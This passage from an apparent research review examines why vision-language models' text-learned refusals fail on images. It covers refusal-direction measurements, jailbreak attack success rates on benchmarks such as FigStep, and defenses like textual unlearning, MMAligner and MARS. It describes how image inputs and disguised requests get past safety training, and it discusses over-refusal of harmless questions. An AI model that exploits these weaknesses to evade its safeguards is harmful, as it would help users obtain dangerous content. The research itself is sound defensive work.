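Zhang and colleagues tested whether the refusals a model learned from text still work when an image is present. For each model, they took 50 harmless image prompts and pushed the hidden state at one layer along the refusal direction they had computed from text. For comparison, they also pushed it the same distance in the opposite direction and in a perpendicular direction. The table gives the refusal rates.

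| Direction of push | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | LLaVA-NeXT (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | Llama 3.2 Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward refusal | 78 | 68 | 92 | 82 |
| Opposite | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right angle | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The direction matters, since pushes of the same size in other directions caused few refusals. These models therefore still had a working way to refuse image prompts after they were adapted to vision. The experiment can't show whether they recognise harm, because the prompts were harmless.

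Zhang and colleagues then measured what share of harmful inputs lie far enough along the direction for the model to refuse. The share fell from 91.56% in text to 42.59% with images for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 88.99% to 51.85% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Each model actually refused about half of the image prompts, which is close to these image figures, so the measure tracks behavior.

They conclude that images move harmful requests to the wrong side of a boundary that comes from text, but only the boundary's direction comes from text. They set the threshold separately for text and for images, each time finding the smallest push that made the model refuse each of 20 harmless prompts and taking the median. The experiment therefore shows that harmful image prompts often fall short of the threshold for images, not of one set by text.

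In the invented example, image prompts might need a first coordinate of 5, instead of 3, to be refused. The model would still answer the prompt with the corrected state (4, 5), even though its first coordinate matches the text prompt's. This is one possible reason ShiftDC brought refusals of harmful image prompts only to between 39% and 74% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The thresholds are also rough estimates. A push equal to the median should make a model refuse about half of similar prompts, but it made the four models refuse 68% to 92%. The image thresholds are probably too high, in which case more harmful image prompts exceed the true threshold than the figures show.

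MMAligner, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on these measurements, moves harmful image prompts past the threshold by changing the model's weights. For each harmful image prompt, it computes

δ = (e − m_harmless) · d − τ

which is the earlier measure of how far an input lies toward refusal, with m_harmless now averaged over harmless image prompts, minus the image threshold τ. One penalty grows as δ falls below zero, and a second discourages overshooting. Further penalties keep the hidden states of harmless image prompts close to where they were.

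MMAligner used 200 pairs of text and image prompts for training and raised the refusal rate on 772 other harmful image prompts to between 99.22% and 100%. Scores on MMBench, a test of general visual ability, fell by about 1.1% on average. The small training set fits the idea that the models already had a way to refuse and needed help triggering it. But MMBench consists of ordinary visual questions, so it wouldn't measure whether the models had started refusing harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

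The alternatives' effect on utility is less clear. Zou and colleagues found almost no loss with ShiftDC, but when Zhang and colleagues tested ShiftDC and three similar corrections, each lowered the average MMBench score by 21% to 32%. The two groups used different benchmarks and probably different implementations.

### Images that lean toward refusal

D'Incà and colleagues computed a refusal direction from text for Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, and compared it with the models' hidden states for harmful and harmless images. The hidden states for both kinds of image leaned toward refusal, most strongly in Gemma 3, whereas they should lean away from it if models always represented images as safer. Yet when asked to caption the harmful images, the three models refused only 11% to 18% of them.

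Most of this lean comes from a component that all images share. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this component by averaging the hidden states for randomly colored images with no content, then subtracted it from every image's hidden state. After this subtraction, harmful images leaned toward refusal and harmless ones toward acceptance. Subtracting the same vector shifts both groups equally along the refusal direction, so the difference between them must have been there already.

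Their correction, MARS, uses that difference as the test for when to intervene. It pushes a hidden state toward refusal only if the state still points toward refusal after the subtraction. The table shows refusal rates when the models captioned images.

| Model | Harmful, before (%) | Harmful, with MARS (%) | Harmless, with MARS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 |
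| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 |

Without the subtraction, InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9% of the harmless images. MARS learns its refusal direction from text, without any harmful images, so it can single out harmful images only if the model's hidden states already distinguish them. Its results are the best evidence that some newer models detect harm in an image and still answer. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 3, which still described more than half of the harmful images. Refusal is also not always the right response to a caption request.

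The lean toward refusal doesn't necessarily contradict what Zou and colleagues found in older models, because the two groups used different baselines. D'Incà and colleagues measured from zero and then from contentless images, while Zou and colleagues measured from the same request with a caption. In the invented example, the image prompt's first coordinate is 2, which is above zero, so the prompt leans toward refusal. But 2 is also below the text prompt's 4 and the threshold of 3, so the image has made a refusal less likely.

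A model can also decline to answer a question even when it has the visual information it needs. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked VLMs harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain if the picture didn't show enough to answer. Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 32% of everyday questions from the VQA-v2 benchmark with the instruction and on none without it. They then subtracted the average difference between the hidden states of abstentions and answers. Abstentions fell to 9%, correct answers rose from 63% to 81%, and wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%.

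The model evidently had the visual information for many of the answers it withheld, but some of its caution was justified. On GQA, a benchmark about how objects in a picture relate to each other, the same change added 10 points of correct answers and 13 points of wrong ones. The experiment shows that a model can take in a picture's content without that content determining whether it answers. It doesn't show how a model handles a dangerous request, because the instruction concerned uncertainty and the questions were harmless.

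A claim that images look safer to a model therefore has to specify the model and what the image is compared with. Zou and colleagues have reasonable evidence that images look safer than captions to LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The claim does not hold in general, because a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse more often, and harmful images make Qwen3-VL lean further toward refusal than contentless ones do. Qwen3-VL's problem is more likely that this lean is too small to trigger a refusal.

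## Whether safety training on text is enough to protect against images

If a VLM can still refuse but images fail to trigger its refusals, developers might fix the problem by strengthening those refusals with text alone. Text is much cheaper to collect and train on than harmful image-text pairs, and the training might carry over to images because of the shared refusal direction. How much refusal behavior remains to be strengthened depends on how adaptation to vision affects the backbone's refusals.

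### Refusals before and after adaptation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, tested the same language model before and after adaptation. They started with LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, which its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and followed LLaVA-1.5's recipe, training the projector first and then the projector and language model together. Before training, they used two classifiers to remove unsafe text and images from the data, so harmful examples are unlikely to explain the results.

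The attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on text and was 96.2% on requests with images. The model's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and languages stayed at 51.4%, so it refused less often without becoming less capable overall.

The text figure depends mostly on WildJailbreak, which has about 88% of the weight, judging by the averages. This benchmark is built around prompts that disguise a harmful request. ASR rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, but only from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, where the requests are more direct.

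The adapted model also refused fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, refusals fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. Some of this change is an improvement, since LLaMA-2 Chat had been refusing far too much. With a second backbone, Vicuna, text ASR rose about as much as it did with LLaMA-2 Chat, from 11.6% to 58.7%, but refusals of harmless requests hardly changed (27.3% before, 25.3% after). This suggests that adaptation does not simply make a model more willing to answer anything.

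### Freezing the layers involved in refusal

Earlier research on language models found that layers 6 to 14 are especially important for recognizing and refusing malicious requests. Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to LLaMA-2 Chat and its adapted version and compared their hidden states. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and around 0.2 in the deepest ones. This drop doesn't show where the damage occurs, because each layer's hidden state includes the changes from all earlier layers.

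Freezing some of the layers during adaptation is a better test.

| Frozen layers | Text ASR (%) | Image ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 |

Freezing improved safety only when it was applied to layers 6 to 14. The number of frozen layers can't be the reason, because freezing the 17 upper layers did not improve safety. The gain is either 17 or 13 percentage points, depending on whether the unfrozen model's text attack success rate is taken as 58.6%, as reported here, or 54.4%, as in the main results.

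The gain with images was only about 6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the safety knowledge in these layers is mostly about text. Freezing can preserve what the backbone learned, but the backbone never learned to refuse anything that reached it as image tokens. LLaMA-2 Chat therefore seems to suffer from both failures described at the start: adaptation weakens its refusals on text, and images don't trigger many of the refusals that remain.

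### A comparison that found almost no loss

Xu and colleagues also gave the captions from their toxic-image study, described above, to the language model each VLM was built from. Adapting these language models to images changed the refusal rate on captions by less than 3 percentage points in every category for all three models. For captions about guns, Mistral refused 52.46% and LLaVA-1.6 refused 51.94%, while Qwen refused 86.42% and Qwen-VL-Chat refused 86.90%.

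One of the three models, InstructBLIP, keeps its backbone frozen during adaptation, so adaptation was unlikely to change its refusals on text. That doesn't apply to the other two, and the test itself more likely explains their results. Xu and colleagues asked models to describe a caption that mentions something like a gun or a knife, while most of Lee and colleagues' text prompts are attempts to talk the model into helping with something harmful. Refusals triggered by an obvious word may persist after training that weakens refusals of disguised requests.

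Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B support this. Lee and colleagues measured a text ASR of 58.7%, while Liu and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 1.91% on VLSafe's plain requests without an image.

### Textual unlearning

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, argue that if the backbone learns not to write harmful answers, it shouldn't matter whether a request arrives as text or as an image. Their method, textual unlearning, minimizes

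L = −0.5 · ℓ(x_harm, y_harm) + ℓ(x_harm, y_refusal) + KL(p_original ‖ p_current)

where ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y | x) is large when the model considers answer y unlikely. The first term rewards the model for making the harmful answer less likely, and the second for making a refusal such as "I cannot assist with this" more likely. The third, computed on ordinary questions, penalizes the model for predicting different words from the original model.

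The first term has no lower limit. If the probability of a harmful answer falls from 50% to 1%, the term falls from −0.35 to −2.3, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. So the other two terms have to keep the model from producing nonsense.

Chakraborty and colleagues took harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and ordinary ones from TruthfulQA, both text-only. They froze the image encoder and projector and trained small adapters in the backbone for 1,000 steps. For comparison, they applied the same three terms to image-text data (multimodal unlearning), with FigStep as the harmful set. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on either FigStep or the broader JailBreakV. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give the desired answers without pushing it away from harmful ones.

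The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs a generic request with an image containing the harmful content, and miniJailBreakV is a test set that doesn't overlap with the JailBreakV training examples. Llama Guard scored both, and three volunteers scored FigStep.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces, ASR (%) | miniJailBreakV, ASR (%) | FigStep, ASR (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
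| None | 75.69 | 37.50 | 53.84 | – |
| Textual unlearning | 7.52 | 1.79 | 5.7 | 2.21 |
| Multimodal unlearning, FigStep | 28.47 | 21.03 | 4.61 | 14.71 |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep | 61.11 | 38.22 | 30.76 | 13.68 |
| Fine-tuning, JailBreakV | 7.86 | 6.79 | 16.53 | 14.26 |

Textual unlearning works very well here, including on Jailbreak in Pieces, where the text alone doesn't reveal the harm. The FigStep column is less reliable. Each volunteer rated 252 answers, or only about 17 for each combination of model and test if spread evenly.

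The model remained useful by some measures. Its accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of ordinary questions about pictures, went from 68.17% to 68.54%. But on new TruthfulQA questions, its average score from a model that predicts human preferences fell from 0.49 to 0.31.

Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This is a serious gap, because one of the attack prompts asks how to build the objects in a picture. A model that refused every such request would get a perfect safety score, but it would also refuse to help someone build a bookshelf from a photograph. In one published example, the model named the crack pipes in the picture before refusing, so at least some of its refusals depend on what the picture shows.

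### An unlearned model that stopped working

In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated textual unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of safe responses rose from 25.32% to 99.46% on VLSafe and from 50.61% to 99.80% on SafeBench, the set of harmful questions used in FigStep. But the model scored zero on two tests of general ability, MME and MM-Vet, where it kept repeating itself. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, its score fell from 36.44% to 24.22%.

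A safety classifier would probably pass repetitive text because it contains nothing harmful, so some of the near-perfect safety scores may come from a broken model. The unbounded first term makes this kind of collapse possible, but not inevitable. Chakraborty and colleagues' own model kept its accuracy on VQA-v2, and another text-only version of unlearning that Hu and colleagues tried kept most of LLaVA's MM-Vet score (26.74 against 29.82) while giving safe responses more than 90% of the time. But the risk of collapse means that textual unlearning needs careful tuning and broader tests of ability than the original study used.

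### Whether image-text data adds anything

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that multimodal unlearning has no benefit over textual unlearning and takes about six times as long. The table clearly shows the difference in training time but not the lack of benefit, because multimodal unlearning used only FigStep, a small dataset with a single kind of attack, while textual unlearning used a much more varied dataset.

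In ordinary fine-tuning, replacing FigStep with the more varied JailBreakV as training data cut the attack success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces from 61.11% to 7.86%, almost as low as with textual unlearning. Multimodal unlearning might have improved as much with JailBreakV, but Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test this. They acknowledge that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes images.

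MiniJailBreakV is also a poor test of whether safety training on text protects against images, because a model could refuse many of its attacks without looking at the picture. Hu and colleagues had a safety classifier judge the requests that the attacks are built on. The classifier rated 65.36% of them harmful when shown with their pictures, and nearly all of these (65.00% of the total) were also rated harmful from the text alone. Some of the attacks move the harm into the picture.

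Hu and colleagues call this problem visual leakage, and they built VLSBench to avoid it by pairing about 2,200 pictures with harmless-sounding text. On benchmarks with leakage, simple fine-tuning on text did about as well as training on image-text pairs, but it did worse on VLSBench. This is good evidence that including images in training helps when the model has to find the harm in the picture, although Jailbreak in Pieces shows that text training can help there too.

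Another comparison that appears to favor image-based training over textual unlearning used a mislabelled baseline. Xu and colleagues report that a model refused more toxic images with TGA, their method of guiding image representations with text, than with "Unlearn-FigS", which they describe as textual unlearning. In Chakraborty and colleagues' paper, that name refers to multimodal unlearning on FigStep, which was much weaker than the textual version. TGA has therefore not yet been tested against textual unlearning.

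### When preference training on text fails

Text-only training gave Lee and colleagues a very different result. They used direct preference optimization, which shows a model two answers to the same request and trains it to make the preferred one relatively more likely. They started with a VLM built on Tulu-2, a language model with the same architecture as LLaMA-2. They trained one copy on text preferences from SafeRLHF, a dataset related to the one Chakraborty and colleagues used, and another on image-text preferences from SPA-VL.

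| Preference data | Text ASR (%) | Image ASR (%) | Harmless text refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| Text (SafeRLHF) | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Images and text (SPA-VL) | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

The two studies differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that text training fails to transfer to images. Textual unlearning pushes the model away from harmful answers and toward a stock refusal, whereas preference training only has to make one answer more likely relative to another, and the better answer need not be a refusal. The studies also use different judges and mostly different tests.

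The backbone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. When Lee and colleagues repeated the text preference training on Vicuna with LLaVA-1.5's recipe, the image ASR still fell only from 97.3% to 89.9%. The choice of test doesn't fully explain the difference either. On FigStep, which both studies used, text preference training lowered the ASR from 94.8% to 87.6%, while textual unlearning lowered it from 53.84% to 5.7%. The different starting rates suggest that Lee and colleagues' scoring was much stricter, but training on SPA-VL still lowered their rate to 21.0%.

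The training method and its strength seem more likely to matter. After training on text preferences, the model still answered 40.9% of harmful text requests, so there was only a modest improvement to transfer to images. SPA-VL reduced harmful answers to text more than the text data did, which means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on images. SPA-VL also tripled refusals of harmless text. Text training can probably protect against images if it makes the model refuse strongly enough, but without a test of over-refusal, it is unclear how much of textual unlearning's success comes from indiscriminate refusal.

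### The cost of safety training with images

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned models on VLGuard, a safety dataset of images and text. Mixing it into the adaptation data cut LLaMA-2's attack success rate (ASR) on images from 96.2% to 3.1% and left its visual ability almost unchanged. But its ASR on text fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%, so safety training on images can also fail to carry over to text. The model still gave harmful answers to 39.5% of the prompts in SIUO, which pairs images with text that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

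Training on VLGuard after adaptation worked better for safety, with an attack success rate of 0.7% on both text and images. But the model refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, and its average score for visual ability fell from 64.3% to 42.3%. Most of that drop comes from MME, where it scored 2%. Random guessing would score about 50% on MME's two-option questions, so the model was probably refusing or ignoring the expected answer format.

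To get safety without this loss, Lee and colleagues averaged the weights of the safe model and a model with further training on chats about images:

θ_merged = 0.4 · θ_safe + 0.6 · θ_chat

The merged model had an ASR of 0.31% on text and 0.72% on images, with visual ability at 61.6%. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues chose the 0.4 using the same kinds of safety and ability scores that they report. With Vicuna, merging kept the ASR near 1% and cut refusals of harmless text from 92.8% in the safe model to 31.1%, but visual ability was 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before any safety training.

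Lee and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a conflict between the aims of safety training and those of adapting the model to vision. Training a model on text and images together from the start might reduce that conflict, but their experiments all begin with a finished language model, so they don't test this. Joint training may not be enough, given the differences already noted in natively multimodal models.

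### Training on threatening or harmful images

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a small amount of image training can make a VLM much safer or much less safe. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes training VLMs to answer neutral questions, such as what a scene shows, about 700 ominous pictures generated from the abstracts of AI safety papers. The data contained no refusals or safety labels. Averaged over three benchmarks, the ASR fell from 68.71% to 23.76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 38.77% to 14.18% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The trained models refused only 2% to 3% of the ordinary visual questions in MM-Vet, but MM-Vet doesn't test harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

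The paper attributes the effect to models learning caution from threatening pictures. But it did not include a control run with the same questions and ordinary pictures, so something else in the training, such as the style of the answers, could have caused the effect. The model that wrote the answers also received the image prompts, which used words such as "menacing", so its answers may have conveyed some of the threat in text.

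Training on the threatening images also worked better than training on text-only safety data. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* attributes this to text training changing only the language model and not the visual pathway. That can't be the reason, because the image training also updated only the language model. The two datasets also differed in content, since only the text data was explicitly about safety.

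In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B on pictures of faces with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated subjects. For each prompt, a judge model scored the worst of three responses on a scale from 0 (no problem) to 100. The average was 70.71 for prompts with images and 41.19 for text prompts. With a much smaller adapter, the averages were 39.12 and 1.19, so a text-only test would have missed nearly all the damage.

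This looks like the reverse of the original problem, with harmful training on images affecting mainly the responses to images. But the two tests used different prompts, and everyday photographs, which often include people, are more like the face pictures than general text questions are. Gulati and Raval also report that the image score rose to 39.12 when only 10% of the training data was harmful. The same figure and margin of error appear for the small adapter trained entirely on harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error.
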